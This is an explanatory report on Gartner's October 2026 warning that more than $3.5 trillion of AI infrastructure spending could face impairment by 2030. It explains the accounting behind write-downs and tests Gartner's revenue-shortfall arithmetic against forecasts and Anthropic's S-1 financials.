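# Gartner's October 2026 warning of AI infrastructure write-downs: its reasoning and how impairment would work

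## What Gartner said and what it did not say

In October 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner warned that companies are building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) faster than AI revenue can pay for them. Gartner (2026) calculated that if this continues, more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. This report uses "AI infrastructure" roughly as *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) used it on the day of the announcement, to mean the buildings, computing equipment and specialised chips on which AI systems run. "Exposed to impairment" is an accounting phrase, and much of the confusion about the forecast comes from reading it as "lost".

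### The terms

Capital spending is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. The company estimates each asset's useful life, the number of years it expects to use the asset, and spreads the cost over those years instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. This is called depreciation. The part of the cost not yet charged is the asset's carrying amount.

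An impairment, or write-down, is a one-time cut in an asset's carrying amount, which is the value recorded for it in the company's accounts. The company makes this cut when the asset can no longer earn back that amount.

Suppose a company buys a server for $50,000 and gives it a useful life of five years. It depreciates the server by $10,000 a year, so the carrying amount after two years is $30,000. Then a better chip comes out, rental prices for the old one fall, and the company concludes that its server is worth $18,000. It writes off $12,000 at once and spreads the $18,000 over the last three years, at $6,000 a year. The total charge over five years is still $50,000. The write-down uses no cash, because the company already paid for the server. It makes the loss appear earlier and in a single charge, where shareholders and lenders can see it.

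Just before the write-down, it would have been fair to call the whole $30,000 "exposed to impairment". The booked loss was $12,000, and there would have been no loss if rents had held up. Gartner does not define "exposed" in its public text, but in the ordinary sense of the word, its $3.5 trillion corresponds to the $30,000 in this example, not the $12,000.

Return on invested capital (ROIC) is a company's yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested in the business. Gartner assumes that investors want a ROIC of at least 12%, which it calls the hurdle rate, so every $100 invested has to earn $12 a year after tax. Accounting rules test for impairment separately, and an asset that misses the hurdle rate can still earn back its cost, so a low return does not automatically mean the asset is impaired.

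The two kinds of company that matter most in the forecast are hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have large incomes from other business. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out computing power for AI. Gartner defines them as cloud providers built specifically for AI and high-performance workloads, according to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026).

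### The forecast and its condition

Gartner's headline claim is that, "if AI providers continue their current pace of capital spending", more than $3.5 trillion "could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030". *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) reprints almost all of Gartner's release, including a second estimate that more than $4 trillion in asset value could be at risk of write-down through 2032 on the same spending path. The second figure appears to extend the same exposure by two years rather than add another $4 trillion to it.

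Neither number is a prediction of losses. Gartner forecasts that returns will disappoint if the spending continues. Company accounts would show $3.5 trillion of losses only if the owners then wrote the exposed assets down to zero, which Gartner does not forecast.

Gartner also wrote that a failure to reach a sustainable ROIC on such assets "would almost certainly necessitate write-downs". It therefore considers some write-downs nearly certain if returns are poor, but it does not specify their size.

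The condition is also more demanding than it sounds, because the "current pace" requires spending to grow. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, an average of $1.5 trillion a year. Four more years at the 2026 level would total less than $4 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) confirms the growth, reporting from Gartner's analysis that yearly spending approaches $2 trillion by 2030. If spending stayed flat, the condition would fail and about $2 trillion of the assets in question would never exist.

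ICTjournal's *Infrastructures IA* (2026), a Swiss article published three days after the US midterm elections, noted that the results could lead companies to cut their plans, given the growing opposition to data centers. This makes Gartner's forecast hard to judge, because small write-downs in 2030 could mean either that Gartner was wrong about revenue or that the builders slowed down.

*AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026), a mid-November article tagged with Gartner's name, reports a total for 2027 alone that Gartner's October figures do not approach until 2030. That total probably includes more than the October figures do. Gartner's May forecast of worldwide AI spending (Gartner, 2026) counted devices and rented computing power as AI infrastructure, alongside servers and chips. A total on that basis covers much more than AI providers' capital spending,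 so it is not evidence that the October figures are already out of date.

Some of the coverage left out Gartner's qualification. ICTjournal reported that write-downs themselves could exceed $4 trillion by 2032, whereas the release refers to asset value "exposed to write-down risk". Gartner's own title for the report behind the release also omits "exposed". *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) gives that title as "Prepare for AI Market Consolidation: Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion by 2032".

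### Who wrote it, and for whom

Dina (2026) reported in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* that Will Sommer, Mark McDonald and John Lovelock wrote the warning. The release quotes only Sommer, a senior director analyst. Lovelock, a more senior analyst, spoke for Gartner about its May forecast of AI spending.

Sommer has expected a shake-out since at least October 2025, when Gartner (2025) announced that the supply of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) far exceeded demand. Gartner expected undifferentiated AI companies and their investors to lose, and incumbents with plenty of capital to win. Sommer called this a regular part of the product life cycle and "not a sign of inevitable economic crisis". The 2026 report extends the same idea of consolidation from AI products to the data centers they run on, where the sums are far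 larger.

Gartner earns its money from research, private calls with its analysts, consulting, reviews of vendors' proposals, and conferences. Its customers include chief information officers, heads of finance, audit and supply chains, investment firms, and technology companies. It sells technology companies a dedicated service, which Gartner (2026) describes in a July release as a source of best practices and strategic views on market changes. Gartner's *Create a Defensible Position in the $4.7T AI Market* page promotes an e-book to technology providers with the line "Consolidation is coming. What side of it are you on?"

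Gartner sells help with consolidation, which gives it a motive to forecast consolidation. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Gartner is not consistently pessimistic about AI, having projected in May that AI spending would grow 47% in 2026. But the motive is a good reason to check Gartner's reasoning, most of which is not public. Gartner keeps its full reports for clients. Everyone else typically gets a short summary, the analysts' names and an invitation to talk to Gartner, as on the abstract page of another report, *Prevent AI Services Growth From Eroding Margins* (Almeida, 2026).

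The public record therefore consists of the release and whatever else journalists obtained. The release gives the main totals but not the calculation that produces $3.5 trillion. Hong had material beyond the release and quotes the study directly. The quoted passage is addressed to "product leaders", who decide what a technology company builds and sells. It advises them to design AI-dependent products assuming that fewer suppliers will dominate by the end of the decade, and it warns of volatile prices and discontinued models even for companies that own no infrastructure. In that passage, at least, the write-downs are a premise for product planning. An auditor or an investor would first want to know which companies would book the losses and when, but the release names no company and cites no accounting rule.

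### The reasons Gartner gives

Gartner's main reason for the warning is that AI will not bring in enough money. It estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing and earn 12%, and that at most $3.6 trillion will be attributable to their data centers.

Much AI revenue also goes to companies that own few data centers. For example, a law firm might pay a software company for an AI assistant. If the software company rents its computing power, only the rent reaches the company that bought the chips, and the software company keeps the rest to cover its other expenses and profit. Gartner describes most AI-native providers as "asset-light" in this sense, and predicts that companies with significant infrastructure of their own will earn less than half of AI revenue. Hong reports a lower figure from the analysis, saying that no more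 than 30% of the revenue will count against the underlying capital investments.

The equipment also loses value quickly. An AI chip, unlike a toll bridge, does not have decades to make up for low early earnings. In the scenario where spending continues, Gartner expects the 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032, when a server bought in 2026 will be six years old. Sommer applies this point specifically to AI-optimized IaaS (infrastructure as a service), which is computing power designed for AI and rented over the internet. Sommer expects spending on it to grow too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before new chips replace the current generation.

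The remaining reason applies only to neoclouds. Gartner predicts that cost pressure and the lack of a business model that sets them apart will force more than 80% of them to "cease independent operations" by 2030. That would include neoclouds that sell themselves to larger companies. Hart writes instead that more than 80% of "independent neoclouds" will cease operations, which sounds as if all of those companies will close. Sommer was blunter about the crowding in a remark to Bloomberg that Dina quotes: "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." A full-stack company sells every layer, from the computing power to the finished product.

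Hyperscalers, by contrast, have other income that Gartner thinks could plausibly sustain their AI investments for years. But a company that can survive a bad investment may still have to write it down. The release does not divide the $3.5 trillion between hyperscalers and neoclouds.

### Reasons that come from elsewhere

Several other arguments circulate alongside Gartner's and are easily mistaken for its own. None of them appears in the release as Gibson reprinted it, though the full study may discuss some.

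Gartner does not argue in the release that hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over too many years. The phrase "rapidly depreciating assets" comes close, but it refers to how fast the equipment loses value, not to the useful life that Amazon or Meta has chosen. That choice affects the size of a write-down. With a useful life of four years instead of five, the $50,000 server would have been on the books at $25,000 after two years, and the write-down to $18,000 would have been $7,000 instead of $12,000. Someone who thinks the schedules are too long therefore has an additional reason to expect large impairments, but has to argue separately that the schedules are too long.

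Gartner forecasts a shortfall in revenue and does not claim that data centers stand empty. A data center can rent out every chip it has and still earn too little if rents are low. Some readers got the idea of idle capacity from EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026), which combined the forecast with Elon Musk's warning about "stranded compute".

The release does not mention electricity, so a shortage of power is not one of Gartner's published reasons for expecting stranded data centers. Hart's article ends with a passage on power demand, but the figure in it comes from NEMA. Hart also suggests that neoclouds will earn less per hour from each chip as running AI models becomes more efficient, while their fixed costs stay the same. This may well be right, but that argument is not in the release.

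## How Gartner gets from spending to a revenue shortfall

Gartner bases its warning on a shortfall, which is the revenue data center owners need through 2030 minus the revenue Gartner expects them to get. Enough of the underlying figures are public to reconstruct part of the calculation. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much AI revenue Gartner attributes to the data centers and how quickly it requires the owners to recover their investment.

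### The spending

Gibson's reprint of the release lists spending of nearly $1 trillion for 2026 and $6 trillion for 2027 to 2030. Hong gives a total of $7.5 trillion for 2025 through 2030. The nearly $2 trillion of spending in 2030 would be well over 1% of world GDP.

Gartner's figures imply that spending was a little over $500 billion in 2025. If it reaches $1 trillion in 2026 and then grows at a constant rate, it has to grow by about 17% a year for the total from 2027 through 2030 to be $6 trillion. Spending in 2030 would then be $1.87 trillion. The "current pace" in Gartner's condition is therefore a sharp slowdown in growth, because spending roughly doubles in 2026.

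Gartner's separate forecast of all AI spending shows faster growth in 2027. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports the November infrastructure figures as $1.563 trillion in 2026 and $2.397 trillion in 2027. Those totals, like Gartner's May ones, are too broad to compare with the October figures.

Gartner's forecast for AI servers is closer to what AI providers buy, and it is harder to reconcile with the October total of $6 trillion. Gartner expects AI server spending to rise by $430 billion in one year, from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027. It attributes the increase to construction by hyperscalers and neoclouds, and to higher server prices. Steady growth of 17% would raise the providers' entire spending by only $170 billion that year. Either much of the $6 trillion is spent early, or the total is too low. A higher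 total would also raise the revenue that owners need.

### The revenue owners need

Gartner has not published how the $8.5 trillion that owners need divides among capital spending, financing and the 12% return, but capital spending makes up most of it. That spending comes to $7.5 trillion if counted from 2025, which leaves $1 trillion for financing and the return, or about $7 trillion if counted from 2026, which leaves $1.5 trillion.

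Financing costs and return may also overlap. Analysts normally calculate ROIC before interest, because the invested capital includes borrowed money. A company that earns 12% on all its capital pays its lenders out of that 12%. Adding financing costs on top would count the lenders' share twice, unless Gartner defines one of the two terms more narrowly.

### The revenue Gartner expects

At most $3.6 trillion in revenue would be attributable to the owners' data centers, which is no more than 42 cents for every dollar they need. That leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion. EconoTimes rightly describes this gap as a comparison of forecasts, not a reported loss.

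Gartner attributes only part of each customer's payment to the data center, as in the earlier law firm example. Hong reports revenue of only $4.4 trillion "by 2030" from AI software, services and consumer products, and at most 30% of that revenue counts towards the infrastructure.

The figures agree only if $4.4 trillion is the revenue for 2030 alone and the total for the whole period is about $12 trillion, since 30% of $12 trillion is $3.6 trillion. If $4.4 trillion were the total, 30% of it would be only $1.3 trillion. Gartner's public figures do not include a $12 trillion total, so this is an inference, but Gartner's other forecasts support it quite strongly.

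The November forecast alone nearly rules out reading the $4.4 trillion as a cumulative total for 2026 through 2030. In the figures EconoTimes reports, AI services, software, and agents and assistants add up to $1.06 trillion in 2026 and $1.46 trillion in 2027. That would leave $1.9 trillion for 2028 through 2030, or about $625 billion a year. This is less than half the 2027 level, yet Gartner expects the market to keep growing.

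The yearly reading, by contrast, fits well. In Gartner's May table, everything except infrastructure comes to $0.79 trillion in 2025, $1.16 trillion in 2026 and $1.60 trillion in 2027. To reach $4.4 trillion in 2030, revenue would then have to grow by 40% a year, close to the table's 38% for 2027. The total for 2026 through 2030 would be $12.6 trillion. Gartner's $3.6 trillion is 29% of that, just under the 30% ceiling.

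Gartner has also used "by 2030" for a yearly figure before. The IANS report *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) repeats its forecast of a "$1.2 trillion opportunity in AI services by 2030". On the November figures, services bring in $1.3 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined, so the $1.2 trillion can't be a cumulative total.

However, that forecast is somewhat hard to reconcile with the $4.4 trillion. If services bring in $1.2 trillion in 2030, everything else has to bring in $3.2 trillion, about three and a half times its 2027 level. Consumer products may supply part of the increase. Gartner added consumer agents and assistants to its spending forecast only in September, according to *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026). A later section covers whether AI revenue can grow this fast, which is a separate question from whether the figures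 are consistent.

### Why the 30% matters so much

The 30% is compatible with the release's "less than half" because they measure different things. "Less than half" is the share paid to owners of infrastructure, while the 30% is the share that pays for computing. When Microsoft sells an AI assistant for office work, the whole price goes to an infrastructure owner, but part of it pays for software rather than computing.

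On the inferred total of $12 trillion in AI revenue, "less than half" means that owners earn less than $6 trillion. Gartner credits the data centers with $3.6 trillion, or 30%, but has not publicly explained how it arrived at that share. Crediting them with 50%, or $6 trillion, would cut the gap about in half, from $4.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The gap would disappear at 71%, but that is more than anyone should expect, since the companies that sell AI products have other costs to pay.

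If data center owners receive 30 cents of every dollar customers spend on AI, customers would have to spend about $28 trillion through 2030 for the owners to receive $8.5 trillion. That is roughly four dollars for every dollar of capital spending. The consulting firm Bain arrives at a similar ratio, estimating that infrastructure spending of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 would need an AI services market of more than $6 trillion a year (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*).

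Gartner's revenue total may leave out some of the income from AI chips. Meta uses these chips to choose which advertisements people see, so its income from them comes from advertisers, not from selling AI. AI developers also rent computing power with their investors' money, which gives data center owners income before any customer has paid for the resulting AI. Gartner's phrase "enterprise and consumer AI revenue" does not obviously cover either kind of income. If the $7.5 trillion includes those chips and the $3.6 trillion leaves out the income from them, Gartner overstates the gap. A cautious forecaster might still exclude the rent on purpose, because rent that depends on investors is less secure than rent that depends on customers.

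### The gap is not the exposure

Gartner has published no calculation that connects the $4.9 trillion gap to the $3.5 trillion exposure, and the two figures measure different things. The gap is a revenue shortfall over several years, including the profit that investors hoped for, while the exposure is the value of assets on a particular date.

The $50,000 server from the previous section could miss the 12% hurdle and still earn back its cost, in which case the owner may have nothing to write down. Its carrying amount averages $25,000 over its five-year useful life, so a 12% return is $3,000 a year, or $15,000 in total. Leaving tax aside, the server has to bring in $65,000 after running costs to clear the hurdle. If it brings in $55,000, it falls $10,000 short but still earns $5,000 more than it cost.

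Subtracting the $3.6 trillion in attributable revenue from the $7.5 trillion in spending does not produce the exposure either. The difference is $3.9 trillion, which is unlikely to be described as "more than $3.5 trillion".

### How much could be left to write down in 2030

A company can only write down what is still on its books. The illustrative calculation below, which is not Gartner's, therefore estimates the carrying amount of all this equipment at the end of 2030 for comparison with Gartner's figure. It uses a spending path that matches the published totals and assumes that companies buy each year's equipment in the middle of the year and depreciate it evenly.

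A server bought in mid-2028, for example, is two and a half years old at the end of 2030. With a six-year life, it has three and a half years left, so 58% of its cost is still on the books. At that rate, $0.79 trillion of the $1.35 trillion spent in 2028 remains on the books.

| Year of purchase | Spending ($ trillion) | Left at end of 2030, six-year life | Left, five-year life | Left, four-year life |
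|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2027 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 2028 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 2029 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 2030 | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.66 |
| Total | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.95 | 3.31 |

(Rounding means that the columns may not add up exactly.)

Gartner's $3.5 trillion is 78% of the carrying amount if the equipment is depreciated over six years, 89% over five years, and slightly more than 100% over four. The figure therefore appears to describe nearly all the AI equipment that companies will own at the end of 2030, not the value it will have lost. Purchases from 2029 and 2030 make up about two thirds or more of the carrying amount in every column.

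The result does not depend much on the exact timing of the spending. If companies spend $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, the carrying amount is $4.3 trillion, $3.7 trillion or $3.0 trillion, depending on the useful life. The share spent on buildings matters more, because buildings last far longer than chips. If a quarter of the money goes into buildings with 20-year lives and the rest into equipment with five-year lives, the carrying amount is about $4.6 trillion, and Gartner's figure is about three quarters of that.

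Gartner's second exposure figure, more than $4 trillion through 2032, also falls between the carrying amounts for four-year and five-year lives. If spending stays at $1.9 trillion a year in 2031 and 2032, the carrying amount at the end of 2032 is $3.8 trillion with four-year lives and $4.6 trillion with five-year lives. A single useful life of 4.3 years fits both of Gartner's figures, giving $3.5 trillion in 2030 and $4.0 trillion in 2032. The fit could be a coincidence, since the spending path to 2030 and the flat spending afterward are both assumptions. Six-year lives would fit almost as well if 75% to 80% of the equipment counted as exposed. In either case, Gartner's figures would cover most or all of the equipment's carrying amount.

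### What a 12% return would take

The same path can be used to check the $8.5 trillion. With six-year lives, owners will have charged $3.0 trillion of the $7.5 trillion as depreciation by the end of 2030, leaving $4.5 trillion on the books. A 12% return on each year's average carrying amount adds up to about $1.5 trillion. Depreciation and the return therefore total about $4.5 trillion, a little over half of what Gartner requires.

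Neither tax nor shorter useful lives explains the difference. The 12% return is after tax, so at the US federal rate of 21% the owners would need another $0.4 trillion before tax. Depreciation and return come to $5.0 trillion with five-year lives and $5.4 trillion with four-year lives.

The most likely explanation is that Gartner wants owners to recover all their spending by the end of 2030. It says the revenue has to "cover" the announced capital spending, and the $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion more than that spending, which suggests this reading. The test is harsh because a server bought in mid-2030 would have six months to earn back its whole price, although it would go on earning for years afterwards. Owners who fall short in 2030 may still make a decent profit on the equipment by the time they retire it.

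Running costs are the main argument in Gartner's favor. The $4.5 trillion excludes electricity, staff, maintenance and insurance, which raise the revenue owners need, perhaps by a lot. But to explain the whole difference, these costs would have to reach $3.6 trillion by 2030, or $1.20 for every dollar of depreciation. That seems high for a business whose largest expense is equipment. The $8.5 trillion also cannot include both a full recovery of the spending and running costs on that scale.

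Even on the gentler test, the $3.6 trillion in revenue that Gartner expects is $0.9 trillion less than the $4.5 trillion owners need before tax and running costs. It exceeds depreciation by only $0.6 trillion, so owners as a group will not break even by 2030 if running costs come to more than that over the six years. Gartner's conclusion that returns will disappoint therefore still holds, provided its revenue forecast is right. But the gap is much smaller than $4.9 trillion, and most of that larger figure seems to come from requiring owners to recover their spending so early.

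### The 2032 date

Gartner's date for the 12% return, the end of 2032 at the earliest, is hard to reconcile with requiring full recovery. If companies spend another $1.9 trillion in each of 2031 and 2032, the revenue they need for full recovery rises from $8.5 trillion to at least $12.3 trillion. After earning $3.6 trillion through 2030, they would have to earn the remaining $8.7 trillion in two years. If 30 cents of each dollar customers spend on AI counts toward that revenue, customers would need to spend $29 trillion in those two years, compared with $4.4 trillion in 2030.

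The date makes more sense as the first year in which annual profit reaches 12% of the capital still invested. On the illustrative path with six-year lives, revenue attributable to data centers is $1.32 trillion in 2030, or 30% of $4.4 trillion. Subtracting $1.09 trillion of depreciation leaves $0.23 trillion, a 5.6% return on an average carrying amount of $4.1 trillion, before tax and running costs. By 2032, with spending flat, owners would need about $2.2 trillion a year in attributable revenue to earn 12% on the same basis. Revenue would reach that level if it grew by 29% a year after 2030, slower than the 40% a year implied for the years before. Running costs and tax would push the date back, which may be why Gartner adds "at earliest".

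## Whether AI revenue is on the path Gartner assumes

Gartner already assumes that AI revenue will grow fast. If its $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone, customers' spending on everything in AI except infrastructure has to grow by about 40% a year after 2027. Gartner's July forecast implied slower growth. It put total AI spending in 2030 at $5.95 trillion, including $2.79 trillion for infrastructure, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026). The remaining $3.16 trillion would require growth of only 25% a year from 2027. The consumer products that Gartner added to its forecast in September may explain part of the difference. The October warning is therefore too pessimistic about revenue only if growth exceeds 40% a year or more of the money reaches the data centers than Gartner assumes.

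### Revenue at the model developers

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On October 26, 2026, it published an S-1, the prospectus a company files in the US before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). An amended S-1 added the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $16.96 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

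| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth over previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure expense ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | about 130% | 3.3 | -1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 144% | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 47% | at least 8.3 | -0.6 |

The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter computing expense is a lower bound derived from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which puts computing and infrastructure at more than half of the $34.5 billion Anthropic spent in nine months.

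Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. It added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the second quarter. It still grew more in those three months than the whole market would need to grow in a year on Gartner's path.

Some of the slowdown may be business that went to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled in the quarter relative to OpenAI and others, but expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again. A customer who switches from Claude to ChatGPT makes little difference to data center owners as a group. OpenAI has so far filed its prospectus only confidentially, and Parekh expects it to list its shares next year. In June, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's last valuation at $852 billion and mentioned reports that its finances were weaker than Anthropic's.

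However, Anthropic is a small part of the market Gartner is forecasting. Four quarters of revenue at its third-quarter level would total $68 billion, about 6% of the $1.16 trillion in Gartner's May table for everything except infrastructure in 2026. Most of the rest is services and software, which may grow much more slowly than Anthropic.

It is also unclear how much of the rest is new spending. Gartner expects spending on agents built into other software to rise from $88 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030. If a software company adds an agent to a product its customers already pay for, some of their existing spending may start to count as AI spending, even though they pay no more than before. The software company then has to cover the added computing costs from its existing revenue.

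### Where a dollar goes

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about 48 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, and 43 cents on staff and all other expenses. Its operating profit was 8 cents per dollar.

Nearly all of the 48 cents went to other companies. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. In the first half of the year, its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), while its own capital spending was only $482 million (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

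Anthropic's results fit poorly with Gartner's claim that asset-light companies keep most of the revenue. Anthropic was about as asset-light as an AI company can be, yet it spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, its best so far, it still spent nearly half. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference.

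Anthropic is an extreme case, though, because computing is its largest expense. A much smaller share of revenue reaches data centers from a company that builds on Anthropic's models. In the earlier law firm example, suppose the firm pays $100 for its AI assistant and the software company pays Anthropic $30 for Claude. Anthropic then spends about $15 of that on computing, so only about 15% of the law firm's payment reaches a data center. For a consultant who advises the firm on how to use the assistant, the share is even smaller.

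Gartner's 30% can therefore be right for the market as a whole but wrong for Anthropic. If model developers pass on 50% of their direct sales to data centers and all other AI revenue passes on 20%, the average is 30% when developers make a third of the sales. But Anthropic's annual rate of $68 billion is far below a third of $1.16 trillion, and OpenAI would have to be several times larger than Anthropic for the two to reach that share. On today's mix, 30% looks too high. It would become too low if customers moved enough of their spending from consultants and ordinary software to the models themselves.

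The distinction between asset-light companies and owners is also starting to become less clear. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will equip data centers that other companies operate for it. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, so Anthropic would take on most of the investment, buying some of the chips and leasing others. Parekh puts its five-year leases of Google's AI chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom, at about $161 billion. If those chips lose their value early, some of the loss could fall on Anthropic, which Gartner's scheme would class as asset-light.

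### Counting the same dollar twice

In the law firm example, the software company reports $100 of AI revenue, Anthropic $30 and the cloud company $15. Together they report $145, but the law firm spent only $100. Adding up companies' announced AI revenue therefore overstates what customers pay. A test of Gartner's forecast should count either the $100, part of which reaches the data center, or only the cloud company's $15.

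Reported revenue also depends on how companies record sales through an intermediary. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense if accounting rules treat it as the seller (the "principal"). The cloud company may record the whole $100 only if the rules treat it as the seller. Before the S-1 became public, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would look closely at this choice, because it would determine whether Anthropic's official revenue resembled the figures it had announced. Anthropic's official second-quarter revenue works out at $46 billion a year, close to the annual rate of $47 billion that Fortune reported in May.

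A harder problem is that some of the money AI developers spend on computing power comes from investments by the cloud companies they rent it from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, but they have also invested in it and buy its products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on renting that company's computers, the $10 billion comes back to the company as revenue.

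### How far backlog can be trusted

Cloud companies often answer doubts about demand by pointing to their backlog, the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. Much of this backlog comes from a few AI developers. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion of that is for Google's cloud, and Forlini reports deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

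About half of the $895 billion is due after Gartner's forecast ends. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic owes $447.5 billion before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. Even so, the $447.5 billion alone is about an eighth of the $3.6 trillion that Gartner expects all data centers to earn from AI through 2030, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before then.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $41 through 2030 for every dollar its customers have promised it. Its backlog of customer commitments was about $10.8 billion as of June. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

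Of the $447.5 billion, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The remaining $378 billion is due over the following three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year. To keep its computing costs at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need average revenue of about $240 billion a year in that period, three and a half times the current rate.

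Anthropic's funding looks safe for the next year or so. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, and Tully expects the share sale to raise another $100 billion. A developer with weaker finances would need new investors much sooner.

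After that, the backlog's value depends on Anthropic's growth. Before the S-1 became public, PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, calculated that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that range from the third-quarter rate, revenue would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% a year. Anthropic has been growing far faster, but it told investors that it does not expect to continue at comparable rates.

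About 70% of the value of the contracts Tully examined is non-cancellable. That term protects a cloud company if a customer changes its mind, but not if the customer runs out of money. The cloud company would then have to renegotiate or rent the chips to someone else, probably while other developers were also cutting back.

For now, computing power is in short supply. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. It said this capacity costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, so the owners of those chips were evidently not struggling to find customers.

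### What falling prices do to revenue

In March Gartner (2026) forecast that running a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, a fall of about 37% a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster, about 13-fold a year.

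The two estimates are compatible because they hold different things constant. Gartner estimates the cost of running a model of a fixed size, which falls mainly because chips improve and are used more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates the cost of getting an answer of a fixed quality, which falls much faster because developers keep finding ways to get the same answer from a smaller model.

Taken on its own, Epoch AI's rate would be very bad for revenue. If customers kept buying answers of the same quality and competition forced prices down as fast as costs fell, customers would have to buy 13 times as many answers each year to keep revenue level, and 18 times as many to match the 40% growth on Gartner's path.

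Customers have not behaved like that so far, because many move to better models instead of buying the old quality for less. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3% to 5% of revenue, depending on which quarter is used as the base, or 13% to 19% a year if it continues. Higher usage added about ten times as much revenue. This is one company in one quarter, and Anthropic warns that it may have to cut prices further, but it is direct evidence that prices can fall much more slowly than costs.

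Gartner expected as much in March, when it wrote that providers would not fully pass on their savings to business customers and that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would rise faster than the cost of each token falls. An agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price of a token falls by 90% and a customer replaces a chatbot with an agent, each task will cost between half and three times what it did before, not counting any additional tasks the customer finds for the agent. Will Sommer, who is quoted in the October warning, also spoke for this forecast. In Gartner's view, the market will grow even as AI gets cheaper, but not by enough to pay for the data centers.

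Cheaper AI could still hurt the owners. Gartner advises companies to send routine work to small models and reserve the most advanced ones for difficult, profitable tasks. It also expects some processing to move from data centers to customers' own devices. If most of the work businesses want done is routine, the number of tasks could grow enormously while demand for computing power grows slowly.

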